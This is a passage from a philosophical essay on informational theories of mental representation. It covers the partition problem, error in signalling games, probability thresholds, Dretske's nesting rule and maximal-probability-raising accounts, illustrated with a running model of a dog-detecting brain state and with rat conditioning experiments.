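On this view, every event also has a content, because every event changes some probabilities. Isaac welcomes this. He thinks organisms sort events into signs and things signified, and do so in different ways. For many animals, odours that people cannot detect are signs of food. We usually infer fire from smoke, but someone who sees fire through the window of a fire door can infer smoke and cover their face before opening it.

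The reply succeeds as an account of natural information, since the vector records what smoke indicates about both fire and visibility without forcing us to choose between them. A theory of representation must also explain error and give a reason to use one list of states rather than another.

### Which states to list

Sprevak (2019) points out in *Two Kinds of Information Processing in Cognition* that every measure in Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information presupposes a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Skyrms's and Scarantino's profiles also need such a partition of outcomes, and R has a different profile for each partition.

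| Partition | State | Log ratio (bits) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Dog | +2.72 | 0.659 |
| | Fox | +1.57 | 0.149 |
| | Neither | −2.15 | 0.192 |
| Retina | Pattern C | +2.87 | 0.929 |
| | No pattern C | −3.62 | 0.071 |
| Gate | Open | +1.17 | 0.449 |
| | Shut | −0.54 | 0.551 |

All three profiles are correct. Skyrms measures the total quantity of information in a signal by averaging the log ratios, weighted by the posteriors. By this measure R carries 1.62 bits about the animals, 2.41 about the retina and 0.23 about the gate. But choosing the partition with the highest total would add a rule to the theory, and in this model that rule would select the retina over the animals.

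Using the finest available partition does not solve the problem of which one to choose. Crossing the animals with the retinal pattern gives six combinations, such as "dog with pattern" and "fox without pattern". R depends only on the pattern, so all three combinations with the pattern have a log ratio of 2.87 and all three without it have −3.62. In Skyrms's vector, the dog and fox entries are now identical whenever the pattern is the same. They differed before only because dogs produce the pattern more often than foxes do. The posteriors in Scarantino's version still differ (0.658 for a dog with the pattern and 0.146 for a fox with it), but the content is now partly about the retina, and adding the gate and the coin would make it partly about those too.

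Isaac's definition doesn't require anyone to decide how to group the outcomes, because it includes an entry for every combination of them. If the outcomes are dog, fox and neither, R's vector also has entries of +2.43 for "dog or fox" and −1.40 for "fox or neither". But someone still has to decide that the outcomes are dogs and foxes rather than patterns on a retina.

Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, calls this the partition problem and admits he has no solution. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for leopards, which they sometimes give when they see a cheetah. If we list leopards and cheetahs separately, the call is an imperfect sign of a leopard. If we group them as "large cat", the call may be a perfect sign of a large cat. Birch considers counting two states as one whenever they have the same consequences for the animals in all circumstances, but notes that in nature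 the consequences vary so finely that few states would count as the same.

In *Models, Information and Meaning*, Artiga divides the problem into how many states to include and which ones. Even if we settle on three for the vervets, they could be eagles, leopards and snakes, or a screech, a growl and a hiss. He argues that any solution faces a dilemma. If the modeler chooses the states, then a call's meaning depends on the modeler, whereas we assume that a vervet's call means the same thing whoever is studying it. If we choose the states because they are the ones the call is about, we are relying on a theory of meaning that the model was meant to provide. For example, we chose dogs and foxes for the running model's first partition because we already suspected that R was about animals.

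None of this is a problem for natural information, because we can say which source we are asking about, and Scarantino's definition is explicitly relative to a source. But if R represents something, there should be a fact about which source it represents, and a theory that gives R a different profile for each source doesn't settle which one.

### Whether a profile can be false

R's profile, like any natural information on the probabilistic reading, remains correct when a fox sets R off. A forecaster who announces a 66% chance of rain every day could be wrong about how often it rains. R can't be wrong in this way, because its profile is the record of how often each state accompanies it. Isaac accepts the same result for smoke from smouldering grass without fire. Fire is more probable given smoke, so the smoke's content is correct.

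He does see one way for error to arise: the probabilities could change over time. Suppose the animal moved from the field to the boarding kennel, where a dog is in view half the time, but R's profile somehow stayed the same. The profile would give a dog a probability of 0.66 when the true figure was 0.93. This mismatch is the same whether a dog or a fox is in front of the animal, so it doesn't explain how the animal mistakes a fox for a dog.

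Skyrms hoped to recover ordinary true-or-false contents from the vector. He took a signal's propositional content to be the disjunction of all the states it does not rule out. If the vector is ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩, the propositional content is that state 1 or state 2 obtains.

Birch shows that this kind of content can never be false. It would be false only if the signal occurred in a state that the signal excludes. But a signal excludes a state only if the state's probability given the signal is 0, and because Skyrms takes probabilities to be frequencies, the signal then never occurs in that state. Imperfect signals are also a problem. R excludes none of the three situations, so its propositional content is that there is a dog, a fox or neither, which is true whatever happens.

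### Error in signalling games

Birch's remedy uses signalling games, which David Lewis introduced in 1969 and Skyrms adapted to evolution. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver observes only the signal and acts on it, and the payoffs depend on the act and the state. At a separating equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and each state has its own signal. Birch proposes that a signal's propositional content is the content it would have at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behaviour.

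Birch applies his account to the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which the sender is either healthy or needy and a donor decides whether to give up water. For some costs and benefits, there is an equilibrium at which needy senders always signal and healthy ones sometimes do. The signal rules out neither condition, so it has no propositional content on Skyrms's account. A small change in the costs would usually create a separating equilibrium at which only needy senders signal. On Birch's account, the signal therefore means that the sender is needy, and it is false when a healthy sender uses it.

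This makes room for error, but the nearest separating equilibrium can give strange results. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) describe a game with three equally probable states. The sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3, the sender uses signal 3 on 99% of occasions and signal 2 on 1%. The smallest change that would give each state its own signal is to start using signal 2 in state 2. So on Birch's account signal 2 means state 2, although the sender uses it only in state 3.

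Skyrms and Barrett accept that a signal's content can differ from the information it carries, which is a significant change from Skyrms's position in 2010. They look for content in situations where sender and receiver have the same interests. The cry of "wolf" gets its meaning from villagers who want to warn each other, and the boy who cries wolf for fun does not change that meaning, even if he cries it more often than they do.

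The partition problem also returns. Birch hopes that we might eventually understand mental representation as signalling inside an organism, so we can apply his account to R. If the states are "dog" and "no dog", then in the ideal arrangement R would occur exactly when a dog was there, so R would mean "dog" and would be false when a fox caused it. If the states are "pattern C" and "no pattern C", then by the same reasoning R would mean "pattern C" and would be true when a fox produced the pattern.

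Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, keep informational content and add functional content. A signal's informational content is the list of the states' probabilities given the signal, provided that the signal changes at least one of them. Its functional content measures how much each state contributes, through the payoffs, to keeping the sender and receiver behaving as they do.

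In one of their games, males can send females a costly signal that they are of high quality. High-quality males always send it, and low-quality males sometimes do too. At equilibrium, a male who sends it is equally likely to be of high or low quality, so the informational content is ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩, which rules out neither. But females gain from responding only when the male is of high quality, so the functional content is ⟨1, 0⟩, meaning "high quality", and it is false when a low-quality male sends the signal.

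The two kinds of content can differ even without deception. In another game, the sender uses the same signal for two equally probable states, and the receiver always responds with the act that suits state 1. In state 2, this act earns the players no more than their average payoff without signals, so the signal's functional content is just "state 1", although its informational content is "state 1 or state 2".

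Error is possible in these games only because of the payoffs. If the receivers responded to every signal in the worst possible way, the informational content would be exactly the same. But payoffs don't fully settle which states to list. Shea and colleagues describe a case in which a signal benefits the sender only in state 1 and the receiver only in state 2. They have no general rule for when to merge such states into a single state, "state 1 or state 2", in which both have an interest.

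### Probabilities that a state represents

None of these difficulties shows that a representation can't have probabilities as its content. Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, argues that some brain states probably do. In the experiments he discusses, macaques watched a cloud of moving dots and earned a reward for moving their eyes in the direction most of the coherent dots were going. Beck and colleagues proposed in 2008 that the pattern of firing across a population of neurons represents a probability for every possible direction. This would explain how the monkeys earned nearly as many rewards as the evidence allowed.

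The probabilities in this proposal differ from those in Skyrms's vector. Sprevak distinguishes the probability that a neural state occurs together with some state of the world from the probabilities the neural state represents, which are the brain's own estimates. These estimates can be wrong, since the monkey's brain might give a direction a probability of 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.6. But to identify such an error, we need to know which estimate the firing represents, and we can't learn that from how often the firing accompanies each direction.

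Shea argues that information alone can't determine what the firing represents. The same firing also carries information about activity in other brain areas, the light on the retina, the number of dots moving together and the upcoming eye movement, but it doesn't represent all of these. He holds that it represents the probabilities of the directions because the monkey's success in the task depends on the brain's calculating with them.

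## Requiring a strong connection or a specific content

Anyone who thinks that R means "dog", and not a whole profile of probabilities, has to shorten the list of states that R makes more probable. The simplest proposals use only probability and logic. One keeps only the states that R makes very probable, or whose probability R raises by a large amount. Another keeps only the most specific state on the list, so "dog" would be chosen over "dog or fox".

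### A bar on probability

Suppose R represents a state only if R raises that state's probability to at least 0.8. In the running model, this threshold excludes the open gate (0.449) and the smell of dog (0.336), but it also excludes the dog (0.659). It keeps "dog or fox" (0.808) and the pattern on the retina (0.929).

Lowering the threshold readmits "dog" but doesn't exclude "dog or fox" or the pattern. "Dog" entails "dog or fox", so "dog or fox" is always at least as probable and meets any threshold that "dog" meets. The pattern has a higher posterior probability than either, so it meets the threshold too.

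A threshold on the posterior also favours contents weakened by irrelevant disjuncts. "A dog is there or the coin landed heads" has a posterior of 0.830. Joining "a dog is there" to any other independent state with a probability of at least 0.42 but less than 1 also produces a content that passes. "A dog is there or the ten coins did not all land heads" has a posterior of 0.9997, although R raises its probability by only about 0.0005.

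We could instead set a threshold for the size of the increase. If the posterior must exceed the prior by at least 0.5, the gate, the smell and "dog or heads" are correctly excluded. The dog (+0.559) still qualifies, but so do "dog or fox" (+0.658) and the pattern (+0.802). "A dog is there and today is not Christmas Day" (+0.558) also qualifies, if dogs and R are as common at Christmas as at other times. If the posterior must be at least 6 times the prior, "dog or fox" is excluded, with a ratio of 5.39, but the pattern still qualifies. So does "dog and heads", because it has the same ratio as "dog", as does "dog" with any number of coin results added.

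Even if some threshold did leave the right state, we would have to explain its value. Roche and Sober ask why it should be 0.95 and not 0.949. Dretske had the same worry when he insisted on a probability of 1. Vague boundaries are not always a problem, since people can be tall without an exact height at which tallness begins. But the threshold affects whether an animal has made a mistake when a fox sets off R, and a number we chose for convenience shouldn't settle that.

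A probability threshold also limits how often a representation can be wrong. If R must make its content at least 0.8 probable, R can be false on at most one occasion in five. But how often animals are mistaken is an empirical question, and there is reason to expect some of their states to be false most of the time. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of energy by running away and 100 by being caught, and that it always escapes a predator if it runs and never does if it stays. Running is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a predator is above 0.01. An animal that runs at a sign that raises this probability from 0.001 to 0.05 is acting sensibly, although there is no predator 19 times out of 20. If its brain state means "predator", that state is usually false, and a threshold of 0.8 would rule out that meaning.

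The case for requiring a strong connection is better when the subject is knowledge. Stegmann considers a sign that raises the probability of something from 5% to 45%. Anyone who concludes from the sign that the thing is there will be wrong 55% of the time, so this isn't a reliable way to form beliefs. The sign somewhat supports the conclusion, but not enough to justify accepting it. This is a reason to be careful about what we infer from R, but it doesn't show that R can't mean "dog".

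### How weak a sign can animals use?

Under Millikan's criterion, a correlation counts if it was strong enough to influence how animals use the sign. The criterion sets no numerical threshold, so what it allows depends on how weak a correlation can be and still affect an animal.

*Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* (Rescorla 1968) reported the original experiments on rats and shocks, where "CS" stands for "conditional stimulus", here a tone. Rescorla first trained rats to press a lever for food. He then removed the levers for five daily two-hour sessions. In each session the rats heard twelve two-minute tones, and most groups also received brief electric shocks. After returning the levers, he played the tone without shocks and measured how much the rats slowed their pressing, a sign of fear.

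His larger experiment used 80 rats in ten groups, with different probabilities of a shock in any two minutes with the tone and without it.

| Shock probability during the tone | Shock probability without the tone, by group |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0 |
| 0 | 0 |

The rats feared the tone more when a shock was more likely during it, and less when a shock was more likely at other times. Rats that were shocked during 10% of tones and never otherwise feared the tone considerably more than rats that had a 40% chance of a shock whether or not the tone was playing.

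In that 10% group, the tone was on for a fifth of each session, so it raised the probability of a shock from 0.02 to 0.10. Nine out of ten tones came without a shock. A threshold above 0.10 would imply that the tone carried no information about shocks, yet the rats learned from it.

More recent work suggests there may be no minimum strength. Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, trained 14 groups of rats to expect food after a small light came on inside the food tray. Depending on the group, food came from 1.5 to 300 times as often during the light as it did overall. Rats needed fewer rewards to start responding to the light when this ratio was higher, but rats in every group learned, including the group at 1.5. On the curve Harris and Gallistel use to describe the data, the number of rewards needed approaches infinity only as the ratio approaches 1, where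 the light makes no difference to the chance of food.

The ratio affected how fast the rats learned, but how often they eventually poked their noses into the tray during the light depended on the rate of food during the light. So the rats' behaviour reflected both how much a sign raises a probability and how high the probability then is. Similarly, in Rescorla's three groups that received shocks only during the tone, the tone always multiplied the probability of a shock by 5, but the rats' fear still increased with the probability itself. A threshold on only one of these quantities would leave out something that matters to the animals. Gallistel adds that Rescorla never managed to derive a function from his pairs of probabilities to a single measure of how far the shocks depended on the tone.

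These results help defend Millikan's criterion against the charge of arbitrariness. A correlation that is too weak to affect one animal may affect another that meets it more often or has more to lose, so we shouldn't expect a single threshold for all animals. The drawback is that the criterion counts only correlations that have already affected an animal. On the first morning of Rescorla's training, the tone raised the probability of a shock but had not yet influenced any rat, so by Millikan's criterion it didn't yet carry this kind of information, and the rats can't have learned from it. Stegmann reports that Millikan later moved further in this direction, and by 2013 had given up the idea that natural information is an objective feature of the world.

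The criterion also leaves too many candidates for R's content. If encounters with dogs have shaped how an animal uses R, it is because dogs produce the pattern and the pattern produces R. R's correlations with the dog, with the pattern and with "dog or fox" are all strong enough to have played a part. To choose among them, we would need a condition on what the animal uses R for, not just on how strong the correlations are.

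### A perfect connection on special occasions

Another way to avoid an arbitrary threshold is to keep Dretske's required probability of 1 but count only certain occasions. Cohen's *Information and Content* explains that Dretske did this himself. While someone is learning a concept, teachers take care to show clear examples, so the signal that will become a belief occurs only when its object is present. The information the signal carries during this period fixes its content, so if the signal later occurs without the object, it is false.

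Cohen lists several objections. There seems to be no principled line between learning and having learned. We can't define the learning period as the time before the signal has its content, because the theory is meant to explain content. The proposal also doesn't cover innate signals. Finally, a child might learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures, although the word means the animal, not the pictures.

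Suppose the animal in the running model grew up where there were no foxes and only dogs ever produced the pattern or R. During that time, R made it certain that a dog was there. It also made it certain that a dog or a fox was there, and that the pattern was there. None of the three was certain beforehand. Requiring a perfect connection therefore excludes "fox" but still allows "dog or fox" and the pattern, the two contents that caused trouble with a bar of 0.8.

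Some theories use ideal conditions in place of a learning period. On these theories, a state means "aardvark" if it would occur exactly when an aardvark was there under the best conditions for recognising aardvarks. If an armadillo causes the state on a dark night, that is an error, because a dark night is not one of those conditions. Cohen objects that the best conditions depend on the content. A microscope is the only way to check for a paramecium, but a bad way to check whether there is an aardvark in the room. Similarly, good light and a short distance are ideal for recognising dogs, but if R means "pattern C", the conditions are ideal whenever the eye is working, however far away the fox is. So we would have to know what R means before we could say which conditions were ideal.

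### Accidental connections

Shea, Millikan and Dretske all require that a correlation hold for a reason. Stegmann argues that whether this matters depends on what we want to use information for. Learning and natural selection respond to correlations whether or not anything explains them, so an accidental correlation can enable an animal to make an inference. For example, when experimenters made rats ill with X-rays after a meal, the rats then avoided the food, although it had not harmed them. But if we want the correlation to *justify* the inference, it should hold for a reason, because otherwise we have no grounds to expect it to continue.

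I think the requirement is reasonable for a theory of representation, which has to explain why an animal's use of a state keeps working. But it barely shortens the list, because dogs, foxes, the pattern, the gate and the smell all have a non-accidental connection with R.

Dretske's version of the requirement uses a stricter test. Cohen illustrates it with two rooms that happen to be at the same temperature. The thermometer in one room carries no information about the other, because its reading would have been the same if the other room had been colder. This test rules out some of the compounds. If a dog had been there and the coin had landed tails, R would still have occurred, so R doesn't depend on "a dog is there and the coin landed heads" the way a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of its own room.

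But "a dog is there and the Earth has a moon" passes the test. It would most easily have been false if the dog had been somewhere else, and then R would probably not have occurred. "Dog or heads" also passes, because it could have been false only if the dog had been absent. "Dog or fox" and the pattern pass as well.

### Dretske's most specific content

Dretske's rule that a belief has the most specific content available depends on a relation between pieces of information that he called nesting. As Cohen sets it out, the information that p is *nested* in the information that q if and only if q carries the information that p. For example, the information that something is a rectangle is nested in the information that it is a square. A signal then has the content p if and only if

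1. the signal carries the information that p, and
2. it carries no other information q in which the information that p is nested.

Cohen gives the example of a doorbell. Its sound carries the information that the bell is ringing and, typically, that someone is pressing the button. We can believe that a bell is ringing without believing anything about a button, so we want a rule that separates these two pieces of information.

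If we again assume in the running model that only dogs produce the pattern and only the pattern produces R, then R carries the information that a dog is there and that the pattern is there. The pattern carries the information that there is a dog, but a dog doesn't carry the information that there is a pattern, because dogs produce it only 90% of the time. "Dog" is therefore nested in "pattern" and not the other way round, so even without false alarms the rule excludes "dog" and favours the retinal pattern.

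Making dogs produce the pattern every time doesn't help, because each piece of information is then nested in the other. Dretske accepted that a signal can't have one of two such contents without having the other, but Cohen shows that the rule has a worse result. Since each is nested in other information that the signal carries, the second clause excludes both, and the signal has neither as its content. The same happens with any two properties that necessarily go together, such as W. V. Quine's example of being a rabbit and being an undetached part of a rabbit. Amending the rule to ignore information that is nested in both directions just restores the result that the signal has both contents.

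### Irrelevant conjuncts

When information requires certainty, the rule at least always has a state to select. A signal that makes it certain that there is a dog doesn't make it certain that a coin landed heads, so it doesn't carry the information that there is a dog and the coin landed heads. If raising a probability is enough, however, a signal R that raises the probability of a dog carries that compound information too. The compound entails that there is a dog, so "dog" is nested in it and is no longer the most specific state that R makes more probable. "Dog and heads" isn't either, because we can add a second coin and then a third. If there is no end to the unrelated facts we can add, there is no most specific state, and R has no content under the rule.

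We can stop this by fixing a list of states in advance. For example, we can combine the three situations (dog, fox and neither) with the presence or absence of the pattern, which gives six combinations as the most specific states on the list. R raises the probability of every combination that includes the pattern by a factor of 7.32. So by the specificity rule, R means that the pattern is there with a dog, that it is there with a fox, and that it is there with no animal, though no two of these can be true together.

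In reply to the problem of irrelevant conjunction, Hawthorne and Fitelson argue that evidence supports a hypothesis less once an irrelevant conjunct is added to it. This is a good answer for a scientist who wants to know which hypothesis the evidence supports best. It doesn't help the specificity rule, which favors the longer hypothesis because it is longer, however weakly R supports it.

A natural repair is to require that R make each conjunct of a content more probable *given the rest of the content*. This excludes the coin, because once we know that there is a dog, R makes no difference to the probability of heads. It also excludes "the dog is a spaniel", if all breeds set off R equally well.

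If we start from the pattern and try to add the dog, R makes no difference. Given the pattern, the probability of a dog is 0.709 whether or not we also know that R has occurred. By this test, the dog is as irrelevant as the coin. If we start from the dog and try to add the pattern, R does make a difference, raising the pattern's probability from 0.9 to 0.999. So the repair removes the coins, but it also removes the dog from any content that includes the pattern. The particular numbers don't matter, because R depends on the rest of the world only through the pattern, which therefore screens off the dog from R.

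### The strongest content above a bar

Thresholds favour weak contents and specificity favours strong ones, so the obvious next step is to combine them. R's content would be the most specific state that R makes more probable and whose probability given R passes the threshold. Each coin-toss outcome added to the content halves its posterior probability, so the threshold limits how many can be added. The specificity requirement rules out "dog or fox" whenever "dog" passes the threshold.

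However, there may be several such states. Suppose a dog, a fox and a badger each have a prior of 0.10, and the probability that no animal is there is 0.70. Some brain state S rules out the empty scene and raises the probabilities to 0.40 for the dog, 0.35 for the fox and 0.25 for the badger. With a threshold of 0.6, no single animal qualifies, but every disjunction of two animals does.

| Content | Prior | Posterior given S |
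|---|---|---|
| Dog or fox | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Dog or badger | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Fox or badger | 0.20 | 0.60 |

None of the pairs is more specific than another, so the rule gives S all three contents. The three pairs have no animal in common, so one of the contents is false whichever animal is there.

A higher threshold would leave only "dog or fox" in this case, but the problem recurs at any threshold below 1. If there are twenty equally probable states and the threshold is 0.95, each claim of the form "it isn't state n" qualifies, and together the twenty claims rule out every state. This is the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will very probably lose, although one must win.

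For R, the result depends on where we put the bar. The next table uses the six combinations of animal and pattern.

| Bar | Most specific content that clears it | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Pattern C and a dog | 0.658 |
| 0.75 | Pattern C and a dog or fox | 0.805 |
| | Pattern C and no fox | 0.783 |
| 0.80 | Pattern C and a dog or fox | 0.805 |
| 0.90 | Pattern C | 0.929 |
| 0.95 | Pattern C or no animal | 0.997 |

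When a fox produces the pattern and sets off R, the animal has made a mistake if the bar is 0.65 but not if it is 0.80. At 0.75, R has two contents, and the fox makes one true and the other false. At 0.95, the content is almost empty, since it was already 96% probable before R occurred. The charge of arbitrariness is serious because moving the bar changes what R means, not just how confident we are about it.

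The retinal pattern also appears in every row. At 0.80, R means that the pattern is on the retina and that a dog or a fox is in view, which mixes a near cause with remote ones. An animal looking out for dogs would be wrong if R occurred without the pattern, even with a dog there, and it is hard to see why the state of its retina should affect whether it was right about the dog.

That content can also pick up irrelevant additions. Its posterior is 0.8047, just above the bar. If our list of states also includes the results of eight coin tosses, we can add "and the coins did not all land heads", which lowers the posterior only to 0.8015. The longer content is more specific and still clears the bar, so it replaces the shorter one. We could just as well have excluded any of the other 255 sequences. We can't avoid the choice by excluding them all, because excluding even two lowers the posterior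 to 0.798.

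## Choosing the state whose probability is raised most

We can avoid defending a fixed threshold by comparing the candidate states with each other and saying that R represents the one whose probability it raises most. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, find this idea in recent informational theories, whose defenders adopted it because any standard below Dretske's probability of 1 looked arbitrary.

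This maximal-raising rule eliminates most of the contents on the long list. Activity in a photoreceptor makes it slightly more probable that the shops are open, but it raises the probabilities of other states much more, so it doesn't represent anything about shops. Among the three situations in the running model, R raises the probability of a dog most by either measure, with a difference of 0.559 compared with 0.099 for a fox, and a ratio of 6.59 compared with 2.97. R therefore means "dog", and the animal has made a mistake whenever a fox triggers R.

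To apply the rule, we need to know how to measure "most" and which states compete. Its defenders disagree about both.

### Five versions of the rule

The philosopher Robert Rupert applied the idea to the simplest terms in the "language of thought", the system of mental symbols in which some philosophers think we reason. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, proposed that such a term refers to the members of a natural kind K if and only if members of K are more efficient at causing the term than members of any other natural kind. He measures efficiency by a success rate:

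success rate of K for term t = (times Ks have caused t) / (times Ks have caused any term at all).

If Ks have caused some term on 100 occasions, and t on 45 of them, their success rate for t is 45%. This differs from the share of t's occurrences that Ks cause. Perhaps only 5% of someone's "horse" thoughts come from meeting a horse, since most come from conversation or other thoughts. But when a horse makes this person think of anything, it is nearly always "horse", so the success rate of horses is about 99%. A cow on a dark night may cause the same thought, but cows usually cause "cow", so their success rate for "horse" is low. Background causes also have low success rates. Your heart contributes to every thought you have, and only a tiny fraction of those are "horse" thoughts.

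Because the success rate leaves out things that go unnoticed, it can give odd results. In the running model, dogs cause R on about 81% of encounters and foxes on about 36%. If every dog and fox causes some mental state, these are their success rates, and R means "dog". Suppose instead that 60% of foxes are too far away to cause any mental state. The foxes' success rate rises to 0.36 / 0.40, or 0.90, so R means "fox", even though foxes cause R no more often than before.

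In *How Neurons Mean*, the theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith (2000) starts from the fact that a dog's ancestors and the photons on the retina help to cause a "dog" representation, just as the dog does. He proposes that the content of neural states comes from the "causally related set" of events with the highest statistical dependence on those states "under all stimulus conditions" (quoted in Artiga and Sebastián). Two events are statistically dependent when one raises or lowers the probability of the other. The causal requirement rules out side effects such as the smell of dog. Eliasmith considers both Pr(R | S), which interests a scientist observing the brain, and Pr(S | R), which matters to the animal because it has only its own states to go on.

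A neural state usually depends most strongly on the neural state just before it, so Eliasmith also requires a referent that "does not fall under the computational description". This condition excludes earlier stages of the brain's own processing. Sebastián and Artiga object that computations are usually defined over representations, so we would need to know what the brain's states represent before we could apply the condition. The condition would also rule out by definition that one brain state represents another that is computationally related to it.

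The psychologist Marius Usher gave the rule two parts in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). A state Rᵢ represents a thing Sᵢ if and only if

- Pr(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > Pr(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) for every other thing Sⱼ, and
- Pr(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > Pr(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) for every other representation Rⱼ.

The top line compares stimuli. A stimulus's ratio of posterior to prior equals Pr(R | S) / Pr(R), and Pr(R) is the same for every candidate, so the stimulus with the highest Pr(R | S) also has the highest ratio. The bottom line compares representations. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate it with a group of neurons, MAMMAL, that responds to all mammals but responds best to dogs. MAMMAL doesn't represent dogs if activity in another group, DOG, makes a dog more probable than MAMMAL's activity does. The running model has only one representation, so only the comparison of stimuli matters there.

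Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, uses only the ratio. An event's "surprisal" is −log₂ of its probability, so less probable events have higher surprisal. A signal's content is the event whose surprisal it reduces most, and a signal that reduces no event's surprisal has no content. R reduces the surprisal of a dog from 3.32 bits to 0.60 and that of a fox from 4.32 to 2.75. These reductions, 2.72 and 1.57, are the log ratios in Skyrms's vector, so the theory in effect keeps only the vector's largest entry. Weissglass measures each reduction from the event's average probability across all the signals in the system, which equals the prior if we weight the signals by how often they occur.

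The most recent version is in a doctoral thesis. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, proposes that a state represents whichever item, out of a set of candidates, shares the most mutual information with it. Mutual information is the average of the log ratio over every combination of values:

I(S; R) = Σ Pr(s, r) × log₂ [Pr(s, r) / (Pr(s) × Pr(r))].

The ratio rules depend only on the occasions when R occurs, but mutual information also depends on what R's absence indicates. Heemskerk imagines a neuron that helps people recognise faces and might represent the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears or the width of the mouth. It shares 1.147, 0.230 and 0.451 bits with these, so on his account it represents the distance between the eyes. (The figures are invented, and the largest is impossible because a neuron active a tenth of the time can't share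 more than 0.47 bits with anything.) Heemskerk also requires that the senses can discriminate the candidates, that later stages of processing can use the neuron's values, and that the function of the system containing the neuron limits the list of candidates. Because of this last requirement, the theory is not purely probabilistic.

Usher and Heemskerk both think neuroscientists already reason this way. Since David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on vision in the 1950s, researchers have often taken a neuron to represent the stimulus that makes it respond most strongly. But this method finds only the most effective of the stimuli the experimenters tried, and neuroscientists also consider more than the strength of the response. The framework in Pohl (2026), which aims to systematise existing practice, has four dimensions: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality.

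### Differences add and ratios average

The maximal-raising rule seems to exclude "dog or fox", since it allows only one winner. Whether it really does depends on the measure.

When X and Y can't both be the case, the difference for "X or Y" is the sum of the differences for X and Y. So if R raises the probabilities of both, "X or Y" has a larger difference than either. In the running model, the difference is 0.559 for "dog" and 0.658 for "dog or fox". On the difference measure, the rule therefore builds in the disjunction problem. However many alternatives there are, it always selects the disjunction of every alternative that R makes more probable, so the animal can be wrong only when the true alternative is one that R makes less probable.

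The ratio measure gives the opposite result. The posterior of X is its prior multiplied by its ratio, so

ratio for "X or Y" = [Pr(X) × ratio for X + Pr(Y) × ratio for Y] / [Pr(X) + Pr(Y)].

The ratio for "X or Y" is an average of the ratios for X and Y, weighted by their priors, so it can't exceed the larger one. It equals the larger one only if X and Y have the same ratio. In the running model, the ratio for "dog or fox" is (0.10 × 6.59 + 0.05 × 2.97) / 0.15, or 5.39, which is lower than the 6.59 for "dog". Weissglass gives a similar example, in which a signal reduces the surprisal of "horse" by 1.43 bits but that of "horse or cow" by only about 0.91.

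This result creates a problem, because "dog" is a disjunction of narrower states. Suppose that half the dogs are in full view and produce the pattern 95% of the time, while the other half are partly hidden and produce it 85% of the time. The average is still 90%. The ratio is 6.95 for a dog in full view and 6.23 for a partly hidden dog, and the ratio for a dog, 6.59, is their average. By the ratio measure, R therefore means "dog in full view", so the animal is mistaken when a partly hidden dog produces R.

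| State | Difference | Ratio | Mutual information with R (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | +0.559 | 6.59 | 0.224 |
| Fox | +0.099 | 2.97 | 0.015 |
| Dog or fox | +0.658 | 5.39 | 0.244 |
| Dog in full view | +0.298 | 6.95 | 0.111 |

The last column gives the mutual information between whether R occurs and whether the state obtains. In this example it is highest for "dog or fox", although it wouldn't be if foxes set off R only slightly more often than an empty scene does. Using the mutual information between R and *which* of the three situations obtains doesn't help either. That figure is 0.265 bits, higher than for any of the yes-or-no questions in the table, and dividing the possibilities more finely never lowers it. So if the rule is to choose the candidate with the most mutual information, the most finely divided candidate on the list can always be chosen, which is one reason Heemskerk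 has to limit the list.

Rupert considers a problem like that of the dog in full view. Typical tigers presumably cause the thought "tiger" more efficiently than tigers in general do, so his rule seems to make "tiger" refer only to typical tigers. His main reply is that typical tigers are not a natural kind, by which he means a kind that is useful in sciences other than those that deal with thought and meaning. He adds that if his rule did select typical tigers in some case, we might have no good psychological reason to insist that the term covers other tigers.

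His theory needs the restriction to natural kinds. He admits that without it, he could not exclude "horses, or cows in circumstances that make them look like horses". In the running model, a fox that is producing the dog-like pattern sets off R with probability 0.9, whereas a dog sets it off with probability 0.811, so R raises the probability of "fox that looks like a dog" by a larger factor than that of "dog". (The same is true of the pattern itself, which is a different problem.) Averaging prevents "dog or fox" from ranking above "dog", but it does not prevent "fox that looks like a dog" from doing so.

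Rupert defends the restriction because he wants to explain reference in the vocabulary of the natural sciences, which recognize no kind made up of horses and lookalike cows. He also thinks that psychologists explain more by assuming that such terms refer to uniform kinds. But the restriction is hard to maintain. A reader suggested that a male chimpanzee may have a simple mental term for females in oestrus. Rupert allows that two natural kinds can combine to make a third in such cases, though he worries that some combinations would produce counterexamples. "Adult dog" might be one, if puppies set off R less often than adult dogs do.

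Weissglass accepts that which state has its probability raised most depends on how we divide the world into events. He argues that a theory of content needn't tell us how to divide it, just as probability theory doesn't tell us which outcomes to consider. This is a fair point about the mathematics, but here the division determines whether R means "dog" or "dog in full view", which is a question about content.

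### Mimics and false alarms

Artiga and Sebastián give numbers for their example of a predator that mistakes harmless drone flies for bees. They suppose the brain state that stops it from attacking occurs in 60% of encounters with each insect, and that the probability of a bee is 0.4 and of a drone fly 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probabilities of a bee and a drone fly are in the ratio 0.6 × 0.4 to 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.24 to 0.36. So if the state means "bee", three out of five of its occurrences are errors.

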